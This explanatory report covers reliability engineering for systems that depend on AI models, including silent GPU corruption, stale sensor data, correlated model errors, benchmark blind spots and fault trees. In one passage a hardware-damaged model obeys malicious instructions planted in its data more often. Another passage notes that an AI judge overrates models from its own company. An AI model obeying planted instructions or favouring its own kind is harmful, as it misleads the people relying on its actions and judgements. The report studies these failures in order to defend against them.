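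Even these figures would be too low for a spare site in the same region, because the same conflict could damage it too. Fighting can also close the airports and shipping routes that would bring in replacement equipment. The events that cause the worst damage are therefore also likely to slow repairs, so an assessor who uses the repair time from an ordinary year will underestimate the risk.

People can be harder to replace than equipment. On 28 April 2025, controllers handling flights to and from Newark airport lost radar and radio for up to 90 seconds when a main line failed and its backup did not start immediately. ABC News' *This redundant aviation safety net helps keep planes safe* reported that five to seven of them then took trauma leave from a control centre that was already short of staff. The FAA later limited the airport to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour, down from the usual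 38 or 39 of each. When the main line failed again on 11 May, the backup worked, but the centre was still missing controllers.

### How stocks delay harm

A stock of parts, fuel or medicine gives people time to deal with a late delivery. That time equals the stock divided by the rate of use. If the distributor's tank holds 1,800 litres and its generator burns 25 litres an hour, the fuel lasts 72 hours. If the gauge reads 20 percent too high, a reported 72 hours is actually 60.

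How much a stock helps depends on how long deliveries stop. In a simple model, stoppages last five days on average, and each is equally likely to end on any day, however long it has already lasted. A three-day stock then runs out in 55 percent of stoppages and a ten-day stock in 14 percent. Long stoppages may be more common in reality than in this model, particularly after a war or an export ban.

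Stocks can also hide a disruption. A clinic with ten days of dialysis fluid looks normal for nine days after deliveries stop. Staff should therefore set the alarm based on how many days of stock remain and how long a replacement takes to arrive. If a new delivery takes six days, a warning with two days left is too late. Larger stocks cost money, and some goods expire. Keeping stock next to the equipment it supports saves time after an ordinary breakdown, but a fire could destroy both.

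### How ordering rules amplify a shortage

Automated ordering can turn a small change in demand into a large change in orders. Suppose a hospital uses 100 boxes of gloves a week and its software keeps four weeks' stock, based on the latest week's use. If use rises 10 percent one week, to 110 boxes, the software orders 150, which is 50 percent more than usual. Of these, 110 replace the boxes used and 40 raise the stock from 400 to 440.

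If the wholesaler uses the same rule, it treats the 150 boxes as the new weekly demand. It orders 150 to replace what it sent and 200 more to build up its stock, a total of 350. The following week the hospital again uses 110 boxes and orders 110. The wholesaler now has more than it needs and orders nothing. The manufacturer's orders have gone from 100 to 350 to zero, while the hospital's use has risen only from 100 to 110 boxes a week. The model is deliberately simple, but economists know the pattern well and call it the bullwhip effect.

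Delays make a shortage worse because many ordering rules call for more stock when deliveries slow down. If the delivery time rises from four weeks to eight, each hospital may keep eight weeks' supply in stock or on order instead of four. If 50 hospitals do this, the wholesaler receives orders for 20,000 extra boxes, equal to four weeks of normal demand. The queue grows, delivery times rise again and the software orders still more. Some hospitals may also place the same order with two suppliers, intending to cancel one. These orders have much the same effect as the repeated requests that keep an overloaded server busy.

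Simple formulas can do all this without AI. An AI system might do better if it detected that the rise in demand was temporary, or that other buyers were responding to the same delay. But if many hospitals bought the same system, one mistaken forecast could make them all order too much on the same day.

Suppliers can discourage inflated orders by asking customers for their actual use and sharing out scarce goods on that basis. A hospital can also require a person to approve any automatic order more than, say, 25 percent above recent use. In the example, this would have stopped the order for 150 boxes. It would also delay a large order at the start of a real epidemic, so someone with authority to approve it has to be available at weekends.

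## Following a wrong output from an AI component

One mistaken forecast could lead fifty hospitals to order too many gloves on the same day, even while every server involved works normally. A service that keeps running but gives wrong answers can do more harm than one that stops, because availability monitors detect no fault and failover never starts.

For example, the medical-supply distributor could switch to its second AI provider in a few minutes if the first stopped working. But if the first provider promptly returned a plan that put insulin in an unrefrigerated van, the dispatchers who could have planned by hand would go home, and staff might not discover the mistake until a patient received warm insulin.

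Wrong answers also accumulate until somebody notices them. If a provider that handles 10,000 requests an hour goes down for an hour, its customers know which 10,000 requests to repeat. If it instead gets 1 percent of answers wrong for five days, it sends out 12,000 wrong answers and nobody knows which they are. In 2025, overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks while the service stayed up.

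### Chips that miscalculate silently

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes or stores a wrong value without signalling an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traced missing files at Facebook to one core, or calculating unit, of one processor. The software calculated each file's size before decompressing it and skipped the file if the result was zero. The faulty core gave the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, but correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52. The machine's logs and health monitoring showed no sign of the fault. Facebook found hundreds of processors with silent faults among hundreds of thousands of machines.

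*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few such cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, said the company expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two.

More recent figures use different units. Meta (2025) reported about one silent fault per thousand devices. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that engineers repeated about 0.25 percent of training steps because the results looked suspicious, and that 6 percent of those repeats revealed real corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. At that rate, a job using 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days.

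The risk to a single customer is small. At ByteDance's rate, a distributor whose daily plan occupies eight GPUs for five minutes would have one incident in about 2.9 million plans. A provider running 100,000 GPUs around the clock would have one every 19 hours. These are rough estimates, because ByteDance measured incidents during training, not while models were answering requests, and one faulty chip can spoil many answers before anyone finds it. Still, the provider can't ignore this fault, though the distributor probably has more likely ones to worry about.

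### Detecting silent corruption

Software that checks only for impossible values will miss most of these errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU. Only 1.01 percent of the corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", the marker for an undefined result. About half were zeros, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers. At ByteDance, only three of the 18 incidents caused visible training failures.

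Hardware monitoring is little better. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found nothing unusual in their temperatures, clock speeds or memory-error counts. In their experience, standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues found that the vendor's tests caught only two of eight faulty machines, but those eight had already passed stress tests before entering service, which biased the result against such tests. A single test before installation isn't enough in any case, because 40 percent of the faults in Zheng and colleagues' sample appeared around a year after deployment.

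A better approach is to check calculations as they happen. AI models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and there is a cheap way to check the result. For example:

- The rows of the first matrix are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and those of the second are (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The rows of their product are (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93.
- The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying the first matrix by those two sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

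If the chip had returned 23 instead of 22, the first row of its result would have added up to 42 instead of 41, revealing the error. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

Rounding complicates the check because it causes small mismatches even on healthy chips. Lei and colleagues therefore calculated the sums at higher precision and repeated suspicious calculations when the GPUs were idle. Their full system, which also compared calculations that training normally does twice, slowed training by 0.86 percent. It missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that the system did not cover. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a different method on two small models, where it detected 63 and 71 percent of deliberately injected faults, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps. When a fault altered only ten values, the detection rates fell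 to 41 and 43 percent.

Engineers can also replay a suspicious calculation on another chip and compare the results bit by bit. Google can find a faulty chip this way within minutes, which used to take many hours. Zheng and colleagues replay the exact training work that raised the alarm, because a defective GPU may fail only on particular operations and numbers. The software must do every sum in the same order, or rounding will produce differences on healthy chips too.

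The distributor can't do this from outside. If it sends the same request twice, it may get two different plans from healthy chips, because language models' output is usually partly random. It can ask its providers how often they test chips already in service. Some of Meta's tests take 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines, while shorter ones that run alongside normal work take days. The distributor should also ask whether a provider would tell customers which answers had come from a faulty chip.

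### Data that stops updating

Even on working hardware, a model can give bad advice if its data is out of date. Suppose each of the distributor's refrigerated vans reports its temperature to a database. At 1 p.m. the connection fails, and the database keeps each van's last reading, which is 4°C for van 7. Half an hour later, van 7's refrigeration unit breaks down. At 2.10 p.m. the model assigns insulin to van 7. The plan fits all the data the model received, so the model may report complete confidence in it.

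Old readings are most misleading just after a disturbance. When a power line trips, its load shifts to other lines almost at once. If the same fault cuts off the sensors, an AI adviser may keep recommending actions based on the state of the grid a minute earlier, just when the operator most wants advice.

The planning software can guard against this by rejecting readings older than a set limit, which depends on how quickly conditions can change. Stored insulin should stay between 2 and 8°C. If a van with a broken cooling unit warms by 0.1°C a minute, it goes from 4 to 8°C in 40 minutes. The reading for van 7 was 70 minutes old when the model used it, so it could not show that the van was still cold enough.

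The timestamp must record when the sensor took the reading. If a device between the sensor and the software resends the last value every minute with a new timestamp, an old reading looks current. Software can sometimes detect this because real temperatures fluctuate, so a reading that stays at exactly 4.0°C for an hour is suspicious.

If the software rejected every old reading, a lost connection could stop it from planning. It would be better for it to treat van 7 as unrefrigerated until someone checks the van, and to plan with the other vans.

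Restoring the connection does not correct decisions already made using the old data. In the hypothetical grid incident that Thapa and colleagues describe, other tools may reuse stale information and delay recovery. The distributor would similarly have to find every loading list and delivery notice that came from the bad plan.

### Agents that act on a bad diagnosis

An AI agent can turn one wrong conclusion into hundreds of changes. Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to maintain 400 servers. A faulty network switch causes errors on some of them, but the agent blames a recent driver update and begins to reinstall the old driver on all 400. If it starts on a new server every two seconds, it will reach them all in just over 13 minutes. Each server goes offline during the reinstallation, so the others become busier and produce more errors, which seem to confirm the diagnosis.

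Automation without AI can also act on a wrong diagnosis. In October 2025, an AWS system misdiagnosed healthy machines and took them out of service. Much of the damage occurred because the system was allowed to keep removing capacity.

Experiments show how faulty hardware could lead an AI agent to take wrong actions. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that a single flipped bit can change a language model's answer. For *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), Rubey, Coalson and colleagues flipped two bits in one of a model's weights and ran the damaged model as an agent. They compared more than 4,300 of these runs, each with a different random fault, with over 2,400 normal runs.

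Many of the failures were obvious, such as an agent repeating the same fragment of text until it reached its length limit. Agents sometimes recovered from a badly formed command by noticing that it had not worked and trying again. With two of the three models, they completed the task in about a quarter of the runs with such a command, but with the third, in only 3 percent.

A few faults led to well-formed but wrong actions, such as an unjustified change to a transaction. These are more dangerous because nothing in their form would cause the receiving software to reject them, but Rubey and colleagues did not measure how common they were. One damaged model completed 58 percent of its tasks, up from 56 percent before the damage, so an operator who tracked only completed tasks would have thought it was working normally. However, it also followed malicious instructions planted in its data in 43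 percent of tests, up from 31 percent.

The experiment altered stored weights, so it may not represent the most common real faults. Zheng and colleagues traced ByteDance's faults mainly to circuits that perform calculations and did not consider memory a source, but Lei and colleagues, also working with ByteDance, found one memory error that had escaped the chip's error correction.

After an incident, investigators should separate the agent's mistake from the decisions that let it spread. For the 400 servers, they could ask these questions.

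| Part of the incident | Question | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Would a competent technician with the same data have blamed the driver? | Better data if so, a better agent if not |
| Permissions | Could one technician using the same account have changed all 400 servers? | An account that can change only a few |
| Pace | Did the agent check the first servers before continuing? | A compulsory pause after the first few |
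| Review | Did the reviewer have any evidence that did not come from the agent? | Direct access to the network's own alarms |

If a tired technician could have done the same damage with one command, replacing the agent with a person would leave a serious fault in place.

### Operators that use similar models

When several operators use the same model, its mistakes can affect all of them at once. Suppose each of the fifty hospitals gets a forecast that is too high on one day in ten. On average, five hospitals a day will over-order, whether or not their errors are connected. But if the errors always coincide, no hospital over-orders on nine days out of ten, and all fifty do on the tenth. The wholesaler could probably handle five oversized orders in a day, but not fifty.

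Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards and contained multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models on 12,032 questions and the other from 71 models on 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

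When two models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong option. This happened 42 percent of the time on average in the larger group of models, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. In the smaller group it happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

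Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option will attract many models, just as it attracts many students. If the answer key is wrong, the test will count two models' correct answers as a shared mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because they make fewer real mistakes. The study also measured how often models agreed when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong, so the distributor can't use its percentages to estimate how often its two providers would produce bad plans on the same day.

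A simulation in the same study showed how similar judgements can lead many employers to reject the same applicants. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.75^20, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would have received no interviews. In the simulation, about 20 percent received none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

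### A vote of three models

An operator might ask three models the same yes-or-no question and accept the majority's answer. Suppose each model is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

The first term covers the three ways exactly two models can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong. If the errors always coincide, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the operator has paid for two extra models without gaining accuracy.

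Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose 5 percent of questions mislead all three models, and their other errors are independent. If each model is still wrong on 10 percent of all questions, it is wrong on about 5.3 percent of the remaining ones. The majority is then wrong 5.8 percent of the time, more than twice as often as if all their errors were independent.

Voting among models gives some extra protection when a question has many possible answers, because models that are wrong in different ways produce no majority and the operator knows to investigate. If the models' errors are independent but their wrong answers match 60 percent of the time, a wrong answer wins about 1.7 percent of the time and there is no majority about 1.1 percent of the time.

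Voting among models cannot correct bad data that they all share. If the distributor gives three models the old temperature for van 7, all three are likely to accept it.

### Checks, limits and reviewers

A plausibility check tests an output against simple rules. The distributor's software could reject any plan that overloads a van, omits an urgent order or puts insulin in a van without refrigeration. These checks need few resources and don't depend on another AI model, but they would accept a plan that puts insulin in van 7, because that van is on the list of refrigerated vans.

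Stricter checks catch more errors but raise more false alarms. Suppose one plan in 200 is unusable, and a check catches 90 percent of the unusable plans but also flags 5 percent of the good ones. With one plan a day, it raises about 20 alarms a year, of which fewer than two are real. Google had a similar proportion of false alarms when it replayed training steps, but repeated false alarms don't make a machine less thorough. A dispatcher who has investigated ten in a row may approve the eleventh flagged plan without looking closely.

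Xing and Lin suggest passing a model's output to a person when the model is uncertain. They don't measure how many errors this would catch, and it would probably have missed the error with van 7, because the model was confident. A second AI model could check the plan instead, but Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

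Limiting what an AI system can do helps even when nobody has noticed the error. Thapa and colleagues recommend restricting the system's permissions and connections, requiring human approval for some actions and keeping a way to undo changes. For example, the agent with 400 servers could change four, wait half an hour and continue only if errors fell. Repeating this for every batch of four would take about two days, which is too slow for an urgent repair. The agent could use larger batches after the first few succeed, though some faults would still appear only at peak load. Undoing a change works better for software than for physical goods, since cooling spoiled insulin doesn't make it usable again.

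Human review works best when the reviewer has information that the model lacked. If the dispatcher's screen reads from the same database as the model, it will show 4°C for van 7 too. Suppose again that one plan in 200 is unusable, half of them because of mistakes a dispatcher could see on the screen and half because of old temperature readings. A dispatcher catches 80 percent of the visible mistakes and none of the temperature problems. A loader who reads the thermometer in each van catches 80 percent of the temperature problems.

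| Review | Share of plans that are unusable but still go ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50% |
| One dispatcher | 0.30% |
| Two dispatchers using the same database | 0.26% |
| One dispatcher, plus a loader who reads the thermometers | 0.10% |

These percentages depend on invented catch rates, and the second dispatcher would help even less if both dispatchers tended to miss the same things. The loader's check takes perhaps a minute per van, but it would not catch a missing order or a closed road. For each important input, the assessor should ask whether anyone checks it against something other than the database before the vans leave.

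## What component benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Suppose an AI provider tests its model on 1,000 sets of orders like the distributor's and gets 999 usable plans. The distributor can't tell from that result how often it will have no usable plan at 6 p.m.

A component's benchmark score describes how that part performed on inputs the testers chose, while everything around it worked. Testers usually set this up deliberately, since they would learn nothing about the model from a power cut during a test. But whether the whole system fails depends on which parts fail together, often in conditions the testers excluded, such as maintenance, heavy load or missing data. Two distributors could buy parts with identical scores, and one could still end up without a plan far more often than the other.

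### Two parts that each fail once in 1,000 uses

Suppose each of the distributor's two AI providers fails on one day in 1,000. If they never fail on the same day, the distributor always has a working provider, but if they always do, it has none on one day in 1,000. Testing the providers separately would give the same two scores in either case.

More generally, if two parts fail with probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both fail lies between these limits:

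max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

The upper limit holds because the two can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. The lower limit is above zero only if *p* and *q* add up to more than 1, because some failures must then fall on the same day. For the two providers, the limits are zero and 1 in 1,000.

Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in a million, which is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one provider failing makes the other no more or less likely to fail. The exact calculation multiplies the first provider's failure rate by the probability that the second fails when the first has failed, and separate benchmarks don't measure that probability. If it is 5 percent, perhaps because both providers use the same network company, the distributor loses both on 50 days in a million, 50 times as many as if the failures were independent.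 The next section estimates this kind of overlap with the beta factor.

Failures can also overlap when providers share no equipment. Suppose one day in 100 is exceptionally busy, and each of two providers fails on 5 percent of busy days but only 0.05 percent of other days. Each still fails about once in 1,000 days overall. Even if one provider's failure has no effect on the other, both fail on about 25 days in a million, almost all of them busy. A benchmark run only on ordinary days would measure a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 for each provider and miss the overlap on busy days.

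### Three bugs in Claude's infrastructure

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers could use it through Anthropic's API or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI.

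| Bug | Began | Where | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | All three services, at very different rates | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 4 September, reaching Bedrock by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | TPU servers for Anthropic's API | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
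| Compiler bug | 26 August | TPU servers for Anthropic's API | The likeliest next word could disappear from consideration | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The routing error at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. The peak was 0.18 percent on Bedrock, and the share stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI. A customer who had tested Sonnet 4 on Vertex AI would have learned almost nothing about this risk on Anthropic's API. Anthropic did not report what share of requests the other two bugs affected.

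About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted could still be small, because each person sends many. If 1 percent of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 36 has a 30 percent chance of being affected.

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. If the distributor had received a poor plan and asked Claude to correct it, the second request would probably have been misrouted too. The chance of two requests in a row going wrong was therefore probably much closer to the upper limit of 0.8 percent than to the 0.0064 percent that multiplying 0.8 percent by itself would give if the errors were independent.

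The compiler bug was a compound failure. Claude writes by repeatedly choosing from the most likely next tokens, which are words or parts of words. On TPUs, several chips share this calculation, and some steps used less precise numbers than others. The steps could therefore produce different results for which token was most likely, and the system could drop that token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

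But the workaround had also been hiding a second defect. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The symptoms changed with unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on. A test that sends one request at a time might never produce the batch size that triggers the bug. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

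*Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that two of the three bugs never reached Bedrock and therefore recommends buying models through a cloud company. This is a sensible way to avoid some of a developer's own faults, but it exposes the buyer to the cloud company's faults as well. The same newsletter describes one example, an outage of about three hours in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service on 29 May 2026.

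### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still give a correct final answer. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed problems. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints rose on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

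Random variation made a small drop hard to see. If Anthropic had run a 500-question benchmark through its live routing in early August, four questions would have gone to the wrong servers. If two of those answers had become wrong as a result, the score would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on programming tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where the model is set to always choose the most likely token.

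With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator would need roughly 110 runs before the change and 110 after it to distinguish a 0.4-point drop from chance. In the worst hour, when 80 of the 500 questions would have been misrouted, the score would have dropped 8 points under the same assumptions. One run might have revealed that drop, but only if it used the live routing during that hour. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

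According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three product changes made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026, although the API was unaffected. One of them, on 26 March, was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had made its choices.

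The faulty change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The bug occurs only after an hour's break in a session, so a benchmark that works through each task without such a break would never trigger it. An unrelated change to the display also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

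### How much a score depends on the surroundings

The computing environment can change a benchmark score even when nothing is broken. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares the same Claude model's results on the same programming tasks under six different limits on computing resources. Under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its allowance, 5.8 percent of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, only 0.5 percent did, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

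Tripling the memory allowance cut infrastructure errors to 2.1 percent but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Increasing it further let the model try solutions that had been impossible with less memory. Anthropic also noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its API responded more slowly at busy times, but did not measure this.

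Terminal-Bench 4.0 draws on this work. It gives each task enough time and memory to keep resource limits from affecting the scores, and it now has fewer timeouts and errors. That is the right choice for comparing models, but the distributor will have to deal with timeouts, so it needs to know how often they happen on the service it will use.

### Benchmarks that repeat tasks and add faults

Xing and Lin called for tests that inject tool failures, noisy inputs and conflicting goals, and several recent benchmarks do at least part of this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA (a set of research and reasoning questions) and τ-bench (in which an agent handles airline customers' requests). They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected faults such as timeouts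 and server errors.

Most models did almost as well with the faults as without them. Consistency was a bigger problem. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and an even split would score zero. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives OpenAI's model 79.5 percent for accuracy, a perfect 1.000 for robustness to faults and 0.829 for consistency. A model would get about that consistency score if all five runs had the same outcome on 19 of the 26 tasks and one run in five differed on the other seven.

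The perfect score for faults is less reassuring than it looks. The test software injected a fault into 20 percent of calls, but then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of success. The share of calls in which the agent actually faced a fault was therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or about 2 percent.

The software also drew each fault independently, so ten failures in a row would almost never occur. In a real outage, every call may fail for an hour. Tech Trenches reports that on 2 June 2026, a broken rate limiter at OpenAI wrongly refused requests from its programming tool for about fifty minutes. An agent could do well in the Princeton test and still handle a sustained outage badly.

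Rabanser and colleagues excluded availability and repair time because they regard them as properties of the infrastructure, not the agent. This is reasonable for a study of agents, but the results therefore don't cover provider outages or the power, cooling and chips that providers depend on. The customers in τ-bench are simulated, and no dispatcher checks the agent's work.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer-lasting faults. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools. The researchers used an AI model to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source tool projects, then injected faults in the proportions they found. About 91 percent were permanent, meaning that once a fault started, it affected every later matching call.

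One study ran two open models on 25 tasks with three kinds of agent software, in 1,350 runs with and without faults. Faults lowered the average score for task completion from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The smaller model still finished 95.6 percent of its runs under faults and the larger one 91.1 percent, so the share of finished runs again did not reflect most of the damage. The larger model did not keep a greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, although the uncertainty allows for a modest difference either way.

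Some runs avoided the faults by not using the tools. In one, the larger model did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. That may be harmless for converting miles to kilometres, but a model's training data can't include which of the distributor's vans broke down this morning.

The two studies' results may differ mainly because of how long the faults lasted. But Iannillo and colleagues also used smaller models and graded the quality of the work, while Rabanser and colleagues used leading commercial models and recorded only success or failure. Neither study isolated the effect of persistence. The share of permanent faults is also probably higher than in everyday use, because people are more likely to report a fault that stays than one that disappears before they can describe it.

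Iannillo and colleagues ran the models on their own computers, so provider outages and competition from other customers couldn't affect the results. Each task used a single tool server, and all the injected faults occurred between the agent and that server. The study therefore can't show what happens when two servers fail at once, or when a tool fails while the service running the model is overloaded.

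Other benchmarks also remove problems that matter in deployment, often for good scientific reasons.

- *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tests timeouts, missing tools, changed data formats and silently wrong values, but only one at a time. The researchers dropped two free-tier models because rate limits repeatedly stopped their trials. A company that relied on those models would have called that an outage.
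- *SSCBench* (2026) injects faults only into tasks that the agent has already solved without them. This makes it easier to blame the fault for a failure, but leaves out tasks that are difficult to begin with.
- The benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses a model on local computers so that changes in a commercial API can't affect the results. The distributor's providers can change their APIs at any time.
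- *ReliabilityBench* (2026) comes closer to a compound failure because it combines reworded tasks with tool faults. But it has only five tasks in each of four subjects and runs each combination twice, which is too little to estimate a rare failure.

### What component tests are good for

Component tests need little computing. The 1,350 runs in Iannillo and colleagues' final experiment took about 58 hours of computing on consumer Apple machines, plus 18 hours of automated scoring. Deliberately breaking parts of a live system tests more layers, but it takes more preparation and can cause a real outage. It also covers only the conditions on the day of the test, so a test run when traffic is light may miss a fault that occurs only under heavy load.

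Component tests also help engineers find the defect. If the distributor has no plan at 6 p.m., a test of the whole system shows only that something went wrong. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) uses simulated tools and can replay the same faults, so a developer can change one retry rule and see what difference it makes. Anthropic's engineers isolated the compiler bug with a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. They also added a simple check for unexpected characters to their release process, and such a check might have caught the corrupted output in August.

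Estimating a whole system's risk of failure requires the failure rates of its parts, and sometimes little else. Suppose the distributor needs both its order list and its planning software, and each fails on one day in 1,000. At least one will fail on between 1,000 and 2,000 days in a million, however much the failures overlap. Component scores are therefore a good guide to risk when a service needs every part, but not when it relies on a spare.

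Even when a distributor has a spare provider, the limit on how often both can fail may be enough to judge the arrangement. If one of the two providers fails on only one day in 1,000, the distributor can't lose both more often than about once in three years. If it can accept that, the assessor doesn't need to know how much the providers share. But the rate has to apply to the distributor's own conditions. A bad score is easier to act on than a good one, because a provider that returns unusable plans on one ordinary day in 20 is unsuitable however it performs on a bad day.

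### Judging whether a result applies

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, warns that decisions about deploying an agent can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty, the computing environment and the judge. The assessor can use the questions below to compare a test with a planned deployment. If an answer is unfavourable, the score still has some use, but the assessor should allow for a wider range of failure rates.

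1. Does the test count the same failures as the top event? A correct plan that takes five hours may pass a benchmark, but it misses the planning window.
2. Did the testers use the same service and settings? Sonnet 4 had the same name on Anthropic's API and Vertex AI in August 2025, but very different rates of misrouting.
3. Were the machines and the load realistic? Microsoft's load tests, for instance, had concentrated on weaker servers than the ones most at risk.
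4. How many times did they run each task, and how much did the results vary? Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the test conditions match.
5. What did they exclude? The assessor should ask about timeouts, refused requests, abandoned models and tasks that the agent could not do even without faults.
6. How long did the injected faults last? Surviving a one-second timeout is little evidence that an agent can cope with an outage that lasts all afternoon.
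7. Did they ever test two problems together? The distributor might ask for a test in which the first provider is slow and the van temperatures are out of date.
8. Was the part in the state it will be in when the distributor needs it? The delivery company's standby server would have passed a test a month before the outage.
9. What has changed since the test? The change could be a new model, but it could also be a load-balancing setting or the removal of an old workaround.

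## Calculating the probability of combined faults

An assessor who has only separate test scores for the two AI providers can conclude that the distributor's chance of losing both on the same day is between zero and 1 in 1,000. To narrow that range, the assessor also needs a model of how failures combine and some evidence about what the providers share.

The usual model is a fault tree. The US nuclear regulator published a standard guide, the *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, two years after the Three Mile Island accident. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation put the probability of mission success so low that NASA largely stopped making such calculations. It relied on part-by-part worksheets and other qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

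### Gates and minimal cut sets

A fault tree joins events with gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If two independent events have probabilities *p* and *q*, the rules are:

- AND: *p* × *q*
- OR: 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is close to *p* + *q* when both are small

With two events of probability 0.001, the AND gate gives 0.000001 and the OR gate 0.001999.

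A cut set is a combination of faults that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every fault in it is necessary, so that removing any one leaves a combination that is no longer enough. In the distributor's tree, let F be an outage at the first provider, S an outage at the second, K an expired key for the second, I a broken internet connection at the depot, and H a failure to plan by hand. The distributor has no plan to release if

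(F or I) and (S or K or I) and H.

Multiplying out the first two brackets gives six combinations: F with S, F with K, F with I, I with S, I with K, and I alone. Since I alone is enough to cut off both providers, the three pairs that contain it are redundant. This leaves three minimal cut sets: F with S, F with K, and I alone. The tree's separate branch, for a bad plan that somebody releases, adds a fourth.

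1. A dispatcher releases an unusable plan and nobody notices in time.
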